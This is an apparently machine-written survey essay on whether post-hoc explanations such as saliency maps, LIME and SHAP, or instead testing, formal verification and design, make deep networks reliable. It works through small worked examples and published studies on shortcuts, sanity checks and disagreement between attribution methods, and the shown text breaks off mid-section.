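# Verification and design versus post-hoc explanation as ways to make deep networks reliable

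## What is in dispute, and what would make a deep network reliable?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a training program sets by working through examples. Such networks classify medical scans, recognise objects for self-driving cars and write the text of chatbots. They often work well, but even the engineers who build a network usually cannot say what rule it follows, so they cannot check the rule for mistakes as a programmer checks ordinary software. Researchers disagree about what to do about this. Some try to explain a network after it has been trained. Others think such explanations deserve little confidence, and that making a network reliable requires testing it harder, proving things about it or building it differently. In this dispute, reliability means how dependably a network does what it should under the conditions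 in which people will use it.

### What a network computes

A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Every neuron in a later layer multiplies each value from the previous layer by a constant (a weight), adds up the products, and adds another constant (a bias). It then applies an activation function to the total, z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a step like this, extra layers would add nothing that a single layer couldn't compute, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron for each category, and the category with the largest value is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights and biases, using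 a small batch of examples at a time, to bring the outputs closer to the right answers.

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The first hidden neuron has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights −1 and 1, the output neuron adds their results, and every bias is zero. When x1 is at least as large as x2, the first neuron gives x1 − x2 and the second gives zero, so the output is x1 − x2. When x2 is larger, the first gives zero and the second gives x2 − x1, which is then the output. The network therefore computes f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|, the distance between the two inputs. For the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden neurons give 0 and 2, and the output is 2.

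One can read the rule off the weights here, but nobody can do so for a network that classifies X-rays, and the kink in the ReLU is probably not the reason. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) considers whether adding any of five common properties of networks to a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, would make that model opaque. Size alone would, since a decision tree with a million nested conditions is as hard to follow as a network. Nonlinearity would not, as a chain of two steps shows. The first step turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone, and the second turns its input y into 4y + 3 if y is above 15 and otherwise leaves it alone. One can work out with a pencil that the chain returns x for x up to 15, 4x + 3 for x above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for x above 30.

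Anyone with a network's weights can follow every multiplication and still be unable to say why, in general, one kind of input leads to a particular kind of output. Pruning the network does not help much. Søgaard notes that it can remove 95% of the parameters with little loss of performance, but for a network of a million parameters that leaves 50,000. Any account of a large network that is short enough for a person to take in must therefore leave out most of the network. Much of the dispute about explanation is over whether the omitted parts matter.

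### How networks fail

The usual evidence that a network works is its accuracy on a test set, a batch of examples that the developers kept out of training. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains that if the test set is large and nobody looked at it while choosing the network, test accuracy will very probably be close to accuracy on future examples from the same source. This reasoning does not cover examples from other sources.

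A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that fails elsewhere. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays from a public dataset, then blacked out parts of the images. Networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. An enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, is visible outside the lungs, which explains some of this. Pneumonia is harder to explain this way, yet networks trained and tested on images with a whole rectangle around the lungs removed still scored 0.74 for it, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Predictions from the patient's birth year, sex and camera view, without any image, scored only 0.60. Something else in those images correlates with pneumonia in that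 dataset, and testing on ordinary images from the same dataset would not reveal it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it meets in use. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms were no longer predictive. A network that had learned to rely on those symptoms would start making errors, even though what it learned was correct at the time.

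An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Image classifiers can misclassify a photograph after changes to its pixels that no human viewer notices. According to Grote and colleagues, the predominant interpretation is that networks respond to features that predict well but that people cannot perceive, so an attacker can alter those features without visibly changing the picture.

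The distinction between these faults matters because catching each one takes different knowledge. Catching a shortcut requires finding out which feature the network depends on, or testing the network on data where that feature no longer helps. Understanding a network's weights, however well, would not reveal that a virus has mutated. No finite number of tests can cover every tiny change an attacker might make to a picture.

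### Four routes to reliability

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a network's behaviour or workings that a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods are feature attributions, which score each input feature for its share in an output. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input and takes the scores from that model. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's activations and weights to find out how it computes its outputs. Either kind of explanation is only as good as its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network computes.

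Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. It includes measuring accuracy, trying the network on another hospital's images, attacking it deliberately and tracking how it performs in use. Much of this testing checks robustness, which is whether the output stays stable when the input or the surroundings change in stated ways.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network meets a precisely stated property, called the specification, for every input in a stated set. For the small network above, one specification might be that if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the output. A thousand random trials would make this very believable, but a one-line proof covers all of the infinitely many pairs. Two numbers in that range are never more than 1 apart, and a distance is never negative, so the output must lie between 0 and 1.

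The remaining route is design, which means choosing a network's structure or training method so that people understand it better from the start. The most extreme version is a model that is interpretable by design. *Position* (2026) describes such models as having decision logic that people specify explicitly and keep to a human scale. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions call for such models rather than explanations of opaque ones.

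### Where the dispute came from

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, started a programme on explainable AI, and the European Union adopted a data protection regulation that many people read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) credits these two events with making post-hoc explanation a mainstream field. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) found that people typically ask for explanations when a model's accuracy on a test set doesn't reflect the real consequences of using it. For example, one model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide who could wait for treatment would have put them in danger.

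Lipton's paper already contains both parts of the later case against explanation. The first is that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability serves no purpose. The second is that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when their makers tune them to satisfy an audience. A year later, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) put the first point more carefully. Researchers can work without interpretability on goals they have defined exactly, such as some notions of privacy and fairness, but explanations can help people judge whether a system is reliable or robust when researchers have not defined those qualities exactly.

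In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2020) combine both routes in the formula "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". They took it from the car and aviation industries, where a manufacturer shows an authority before release that the product meets its requirements, and investigators explain any unexpected behaviour afterwards. Certification here includes both proof and testing. On this view the routes hardly compete, since they do different jobs at different times. But the comparison only shows that someone has to do the investigator's job, and doesn't establish whether existing explanation methods are adequate for it.

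### What explanation is for besides reliability

People also want explanations for purposes other than reliability. A bank whose network judges 99 applicants in 100 correctly may still owe those it refuses a reason they can challenge. Lipton observes that, for this purpose, an explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that the popular attribution methods LIME and SHAP cannot meet this standard, because an applicant who disputes their output is disputing an approximation of the model rather than the model itself. The same paper calls legal rights to explanation weak because they do not require the explanation to be faithful. These are serious complaints about the tools and the law, but they do not justify giving the applicant test results instead of an explanation.

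Scientific discovery is another such use, and even a faithful explanation of a reliable network may not be enough for it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that a scientist can know that a model predicts well, and what it relies on, without knowing whether the phenomenon itself works that way. For example, researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays who abstained from beer. The Medical Independent (2025) quotes the networks' score as 0.73, on the same scale as the pneumonia scores above. A faithful explanation of these networks might trace their predictions to differences between X-ray machines, but it would not reveal any effect of beer on knees.

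The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks one can justify using a model without understanding its inner workings, but she makes exceptions for discovery and public trust. Grote and colleagues doubt the first exception because a hypothesis must hold up in further experiments wherever it came from. Either way, showing that tests or proofs are better than explanations at making networks reliable would not settle what a refused applicant is owed or what a scientist may conclude.

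### Two claims, not one

Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, place philosophers who write on this subject on a spectrum from Optimists to Pessimists. The Pessimists hold that there are principled reasons to be suspicious of post-hoc explanations and that there are better ways to make networks reliable. These two claims need separate evidence, though people tend to assert them together.

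The first claim rests on the suspicion that an explanation may not match what the network computes, and that the reader has no way to tell. Afroogh and colleagues offer something close to a proof of this. If a second, simpler model matched the network completely, they say, the network would no longer be a black box, so an explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This seems to overlook that a statement can be true of a network and still leave nearly everything out. For example, "swapping the inputs does not change the output" is true of the small network above, but nobody could compute a distance from it. Knoks and Raleigh explain the difficulty better. An economist who simplifies an economy chose what to leave out and has some idea when the omission will matter, whereas someone who simplifies a trained network has no independent view of the original and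 so cannot say when the missing part will become important. Knoks and Raleigh conclude that simplified explanations can in principle give real understanding, but that the worry about false understanding remains until somebody works out when a simplification is safe.

Supporters of the second claim, that testing, proof and better design do more for reliability, include philosophers who hold that tests and a good record can justify relying on a network nobody can explain. Afroogh and colleagues want scientific communities to certify performance through "verification", by which they mean domain experts checking predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This is testing in the sense used above, not mathematical proof. They attack only explanations meant to win users' trust, a narrower target than their title suggests, and grant that the same tools are useful for debugging. That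 concession is significant, because a developer who uses those tools to find and remove a shortcut has made the network more reliable.

The first claim could be true and the second false. Every available explanation of a chest X-ray network might be worthless, and testing might still miss the shortcut if all the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images. Proof might not help either, because nobody knows how to specify, in terms of pixels, what makes an image show pneumonia. In that case no method would be good enough, and it might be sensible not to use the network. The reverse is also possible. An explanation could be perfectly faithful, and the developers could still learn nothing from it that they hadn't learned from their tests.

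Knoks and Raleigh agree with the Optimists that explanation is possible in principle, and with the Pessimists that a record of accuracy is, at least sometimes, reason enough to trust an opaque network. How often it is enough depends on the risk of a surprising input. They think this risk is small for a network that reads standardised scans of a single organ, but it grows with the variety of inputs the network may meet. Robustness analysis, which checks performance under a range of conditions, should measure how much the risk grows, but they regard it as an unfulfilled promise until someone can specify which conditions to vary.

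## Do feature attributions describe what a network does?

Much of the evidence on whether post-hoc explanations match what a network computes concerns feature attributions. Given a chest X-ray and a network's diagnosis, an attribution method returns a number for every pixel, usually shown over the image as a heat map, or saliency map. Whether the map describes the network depends on what the numbers mean, and the best-known methods define them differently.

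### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest saliency map shows gradients. If S is the network's output for one category, the score of input xi is the partial derivative ∂S/∂xi, the rate at which S changes as xi changes and every other input stays fixed. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass, working back from the output and combining the derivatives of each layer. The scores are exact only for tiny changes. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even for pixels on which the output depends heavily.

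Integrated Gradients is a variant meant to deal with this levelling off. It averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input b, often a black image, to the real input x, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two values of the pixel:

IGi = (xi − bi) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xi dα

LIME needs only the network's outputs, not its derivatives. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes how it would explain a refused loan. LIME makes many copies of the application, altering details such as salary and credit score, and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. For a photograph, the altered copies have patches greyed out. The linear model only has to approximate the network near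 this one input, and a user can measure how well it does.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the network's output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S keep their real values and the rest take values from a baseline, which can be a single reference input or an average over many inputs from the data. With N as the set of all d features, the score of feature j is its Shapley value:

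φj = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ), summed over every set S of features in N that leaves out j

Suppose the features are switched from their baseline values to their real values one at a time. The Shapley value of feature j is the change in the output when j is switched, averaged over every possible order of switching. The factorials in the formula count these orders. The scores always add up to the real output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. Because the number of feature sets doubles with every extra feature, software usually estimates the scores rather than computing them exactly.

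### The scores for a network small enough to check

The network from the previous section, f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|, outputs 0 at both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). If x1 is switched from 0 to 1 first, the output rises to 1, and switching x2 then lowers it back to 0, so x1 gets +1 and x2 gets −1. If x2 is switched first, x1 gets −1 and x2 gets +1. Each input's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 0.

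Yet changing either input alone back to 0 moves the output from 0 to 1. Each input has a large effect, but the sign of that effect depends on the other input, so the positive and negative effects cancel in the average. It is therefore wrong to read either zero as "this input makes no difference". A network that outputs 0 for every input would get the same two zeros, and so would one that computes 1,000 × |x1 − x2|.

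With (1, 0) as the baseline, the output starts at 1. Since x1 is already 1, only x2 changes, and switching it from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1 in either order. The Shapley values are 0 for x1 and −1 for x2, which seem to attribute the whole change to x2, although the network treats its two inputs alike. If the baseline is instead an average over inputs drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, both values are −1/6.

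All of these answers are calculated correctly. Shapley values divide up the difference between two outputs, and that difference depends on the baseline. With (0, 0), the difference was zero. A Shapley value therefore means little without its baseline, and even when the baseline is known, a value of zero doesn't show that a feature is unimportant.

LIME also gives two zeros at (1, 1) if it scatters its altered copies evenly around that point. Reversing both changes leaves the network's output the same, so the best linear fit is flat. But a flat fit predicts the network's outputs no better than their average does, so a user who checks the fit will see that something is wrong. The gradient is undefined at (1, 1), where the function has a kink. It is (1, −1) at (1.01, 1) and (−1, 1) at (1, 1.01), and both are correct for tiny changes.

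### What complete scores cannot settle

The problem extends beyond toy networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that any method that is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the score that the feature's own function would get alone.

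The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in a chosen way near the input and vary freely farther away. All but very small ReLU networks meet the second assumption, because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

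The functions f(t) = t and g(t) = 3 × ReLU(t) − 4 × ReLU(t − 1/2) illustrate the argument with a single input. Both equal 0 at the baseline t = 0 and 1 at t = 1, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 at t = 1 for both functions. But raising t slightly above 1 raises f and lowers g. If t were an applicant's income and the output a credit rating, the applicant could not tell from the score whether earning more would improve the rating.

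Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting feature attributions as a statistical test in which the user must decide, from the attribution scores alone, which of two behaviours the model has. Models with opposite behaviour can have the same scores, so any rule for reading the scores gives the same answer for both. If the rule is right about one model with probability p, it is right about the other with probability at most 1 − p, which is no better than guessing with a biased coin.

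This worst-case result leaves open whether attributions are useful on the networks people actually build. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined average performance, and found that the methods could fail both over randomly drawn polynomials and on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They give the example of a team that used Shapley values to decide which entry criteria for a clinical trial could be dropped. The team concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival, which may have been true but does not follow from the values.

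The theorem does not apply to plain gradients when the changes are very small, or to most methods when the model is linear. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. Sourget and colleagues did much the same when they blacked out the lungs in chest X-rays and measured how well networks still performed. If a question is exact enough to check an attribution score against, testing can often answer it without the score. Attribution methods can still suggest which of many thousands of features to test.

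Another criticism is that attributions give importance to features that are statistically unrelated to what the network predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that do this. Suppose one measurement is the true signal plus glare, and a second is the glare alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets a large score although it carries no information about the signal by itself. A doctor who took the glare measurement for a symptom would be mistaken. But the model does use it, and a faulty glare sensor would spoil the predictions, so the score is right for someone checking reliability.

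### Testing the methods on networks that have learned nothing

A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph may not reflect what the network has learned, since a program that only finds edges would highlight the bird too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until all the learned weights were gone, and compared the maps before and after. They also randomised single layers on their own. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised those images, reaching more than 95% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change a good deal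 in both tests.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, and on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They ran the label test on the smaller networks. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper maps by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the way back, failed. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomised, as did those of a hybrid with GradCAM.

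In Integrated Gradients maps, the bird was still recognizable after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores lost any relation to the originals almost at once. The method multiplies its derivatives by the pixel values (measured from the baseline), so the image remains visible in the map even when the derivatives are noise. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at maps is a poor way to judge them.

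Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome depends on the images. When an image shows a single digit on a black background, there is nothing else to highlight, so maps of a trained network and a random one may look alike even if the method is sound. They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to use something that a random one would not single out. In one task, each image held a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image paired two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for trained and random networks, and the maps highlighted the right object.

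Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example maps. Adebayo and colleagues warned about this kind of evidence, though here the tasks fix what the right answer should be. The examples show that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the network. But if the map for an ordinary photograph would look the same had the network learned nothing, the map is still no evidence of what the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, is too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad.

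In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined how randomization tests measure the similarity of attribution maps and showed how easy the tests are to pass. One common measure, SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch and depends on how much their values vary together. Two maps of unrelated random noise do not vary together, so they score as very different, and noise passes the test almost perfectly. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they did so well on the test.

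Binder and colleagues also argue that some similarity is expected. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them won't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. This is a good objection to scores from partly randomised networks, but it does not explain the failure of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same when every layer was random.

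A different test nearly reversed the ranking. Binder and colleagues blurred parts of each image according to their scores and tracked the network's prediction. If the scores are accurate, blurring the highest-scoring parts should change the prediction most. Guided backpropagation clearly did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. But this test uses blurred images, which are unlike anything in the training data, and the earlier test uses random networks, which are unlike trained ones, so neither result is a reason to dismiss the other.

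Researchers still use the randomisation test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises every layer and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. The choice of measure can decide the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means that two maps have the same proportions, but their top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a classifier and found that one method's ranking of pixels barely changed, with a correlation of about 1.00, while SSIM fell to around 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task. Even "necessary" seems a little strong after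 Yona and Greenfeld, unless the right map for the task should change under randomisation.

### When methods disagree

People who use attribution methods at work have noticed that different methods can explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen conflicting explanations. They minded when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Hardly any minded that the raw numbers differed, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are in different units. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

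Krishna and colleagues measured how much feature attributions disagree. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. For example, two lists of five with two features in common have a feature agreement of 0.4. They applied such measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found frequent disagreement for every kind of model and data. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

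Disagreement alone does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. The small network's Shapley values changed with the baseline, although each set was correct, and LIME and SHAP differ by more than a baseline. Users may be mistaken to treat the methods as rival answers to one question, but the methods are commonly presented as ways to find which features mattered, and a typical output gives users little reason to think they answer different questions.

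One response to conflicting explanations of a network is to train the network so that they agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to adjust the amount of disagreement during training, but takes no position on whether the explanations are good. Training for agreement removes disagreement as a warning sign, and a developer would still need separate evidence that the explanations are faithful.

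Attribution maps can also differ because the networks themselves differ. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The networks may well have learned to rely on different parts of the recording, in which case the maps could differ and still be correct. Either way, the result is discouraging for a cardiologist who hopes to discover which part of a heartbeat reveals a disease.

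### How much one explanation can reveal

An explanation can be perfectly faithful but uninformative, such as "The network refused the loan because its output was *refuse*." *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), later renamed *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proposes a definition of informativeness. It represents what the user already knows as a class of functions to which the model must belong. The model's output at one input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation can rule out more. The explanation is informative if the functions that remain are, as a class, less flexible than those that remained after the output alone.

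Their measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity. Pick n inputs from the data, label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the class that fits these labels best. The average quality of the best fit, over many draws, is the complexity:

Rn(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σi f(xi) ]

Here the σi are the random labels, and the maximum is, strictly speaking, a least upper bound. If a class can fit any labels, the explanation has not constrained it.

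By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if all one knows is that the model is differentiable. One can change such a function very close to the input being explained to give it the required gradient there, without changing its values at n other inputs. SHAP draws on much more of the input space, so its failure is less obvious, but Günther and colleagues show that it is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores they consider depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can fit any n random labels inside regions small enough to avoid all those inputs.

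The results reverse when the user knows more about the model. Gradients are informative if the user knows a limit on their size and on how quickly they change between inputs, and SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. A developer could also guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input, though someone would have to establish that guarantee.

Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, local explanations of complex models provide no tangible information. That is true for a user who knows nothing else about the model, but the class of all differentiable functions includes functions much more erratic than most people expect a trained classifier to be. They acknowledge that accurate image classifiers with gently changing gradients exist. They also acknowledge that their theory does not yet measure how much an explanation reveals,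 so an explanation that barely narrows the possibilities counts as informative, as does one that leaves only one. The theorems do establish that the information in an attribution depends on background knowledge about the network, which the attribution does not supply. They hold whether or not the provider of the explanation is honest, and a dishonest provider can also manipulate many attribution methods to make a model look harmless.

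### The missing ground truth

Philosophers describe the difficulty common to these experiments as a missing ground truth. Checking a thermometer requires another way of knowing the temperature, but there is usually no other way of knowing the right explanation of a large network. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose relying on consistency instead, and offer two criteria.

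Explanation method robustness requires a single method to give similar explanations for similar networks or decisions, and different explanations for different ones. Explanatory robustness requires several methods with the same goal to agree about the same network or decision, and not to agree when the networks or decisions differ. Methods can agree because they share an error, so a method's agreement with others is evidence only if it meets the first criterion. Schuster and Boge cite Adebayo and colleagues' results to claim that most saliency maps fail to give different explanations for different networks. This claim is too sweeping, because plain gradients and GradCAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

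The small network shows both the value of these criteria and a problem with them. At (1, 1), LIME and SHAP with baseline (0, 0) misleadingly agree on two zeros. Requiring different explanations for different networks would catch this, because a network that always outputs 0 gets the same zeros. But requiring similar explanations for similar decisions would also reject the gradient, which flips from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) between two almost identical inputs with identical outputs. The gradient is exactly right at both points, and its flip reflects an abrupt change in the network itself, which a developer worried about robustness would want to know about.

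Schuster and Boge do not claim that consistent explanations are correct, and they leave open how often consistency and correctness go together. One could measure this on tasks built so that the right answer is known, like those of Yona and Greenfeld. It is also unclear whether opacity is why the ground truth is missing. The function |x1 − x2| is fully transparent, yet x1 has no single correct score at (1, 1) until someone specifies which input to change and how. Running the network then gives the answer. For a large network, too, the ground truth is missing partly because the question has not been stated exactly.

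### Rationalisation or simplification?

Some critics think that improving the methods would not help. Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine in 2021, called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because the reasons they offer need not be the reasons behind the prediction. Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection and sets it out in three premises: the explanation is a model that computes a different function from the network, it matches the network's outputs imperfectly, and a model that differs in both ways probably gives no significant understanding of the network.

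Fleisher accepts the first two premises, which are plainly true of LIME, but rejects the third because science has many counterexamples. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, yet people who learn the law understand gases better. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Such falsehoods make a model simple enough to grasp, mark some factors as negligible and isolate the pattern the scientist cares about. Fleisher argues that LIME's linear model does all three for a network. When LIME greys out most of a photograph, the grey marks the parts that made no important difference to the network's decision.

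This argument answers the claim that post-hoc explanation cannot work even in principle, because a simplification can be false in detail and still convey something true and useful. The argument also fits how LIME works, since one can check the linear model's predictions against the network on new examples, much as a physicist checks the gas law against a gas. The check is easier for a network because it can be run on as many new inputs as needed.

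The comparison is weakest on negligible factors. Physicists can leave out the forces between molecules because they know at what pressures and temperatures those forces are small. A zero from LIME or SHAP may mean that a feature has no effect, or that it has large effects that cancel, as at (1, 1). Knoks and Raleigh similarly worried that someone who simplifies a trained network cannot say when the missing part will become important. Fleisher answers that scientists often know a complex system only through their models, and judge the models by how well they predict. He admits that current explanation methods often fall short of this standard, citing Krishna and colleagues' findings on disagreement, and that successful uses may be rare. Engineers know the limits of the gas law and use a better equation outside them. To find the limits of an attribution for a chest X-ray network, someone has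 to alter the X-rays, run the network again and see where the explanation stops predicting what the network does.

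## Do explanations help people find a network's faults?

An attribution map that isn't completely faithful can still be useful if it gives a developer the right suspicion to test. The best-known successes of post-hoc explanation worked this way. Doctors and other users find it harder to notice a strange explanation and reject the prediction, as many people hope they will, because they typically have one case to decide, little time and no way to experiment on the network.

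### Horse photographs and COVID-19 X-rays

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers, a deep network and an older kind called a Fisher vector model, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the output and divides it among the pixels. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

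The older Fisher vector model used the famous shortcut of recognizing horses by a tag in the picture, but the deep network did not. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari made the Fisher vector model call the car a horse.

The deep network had a different fault. It accepted only square images, so software padded the borders of the others, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 categories without noticing the fault. They found it with SpRAy, a program that sorts a whole dataset's heat maps into groups, each of which may reflect a different strategy. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

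Testing the network on photographs from elsewhere would probably have exposed its reliance on the tag, though the developers would still have had to work out why accuracy had dropped. The padding is better evidence for the value of explanations. The same software would pad new photographs, and aeroplanes often have blue sky behind them, so the network might well have passed an outside test by using the same shortcut.

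DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used both explanations and tests on outside data to examine networks they had trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Following common practice, they took the positive and negative images from different places, with 408 positives from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negatives from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

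The outside test had shown that something was wrong, and saliency maps suggested what it was. They often highlighted the left and right markers on the X-rays, arrows, and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks relied on how patients were positioned. These experiments are better evidence than the maps, but without the maps the researchers might not have known which experiments to try.

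Positioning also differed between positive and negative patients in the Spanish data, so a network that relied on it would score misleadingly well on the outside test. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. A COVID-19 classifier could use that if more men than women were infected, although this doesn't prove that any classifier did. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that outside tests may be insufficient and that hospitals should require explainable AI before using such systems.

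Their evidence supports the warning about outside tests more than it supports requiring explanations, because there are other ways to look for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can tell a dataset's COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in the public dataset COVIDx, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The method doesn't require explaining a classifier, but someone has to think of the shortcut first.

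### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues already knew from the outside test that their networks had a problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues investigated whether explanations help a developer who has no such warning. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in the training images of one category. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

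The researchers tested whether a network relied on a planted shortcut by adding the shortcut to images that the network had placed in other categories. They classed the network as faulty if this switched its answer to the shortcut's category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if its answer switched less than 10% of the time for every planted shortcut. They therefore knew what a correct explanation should show.

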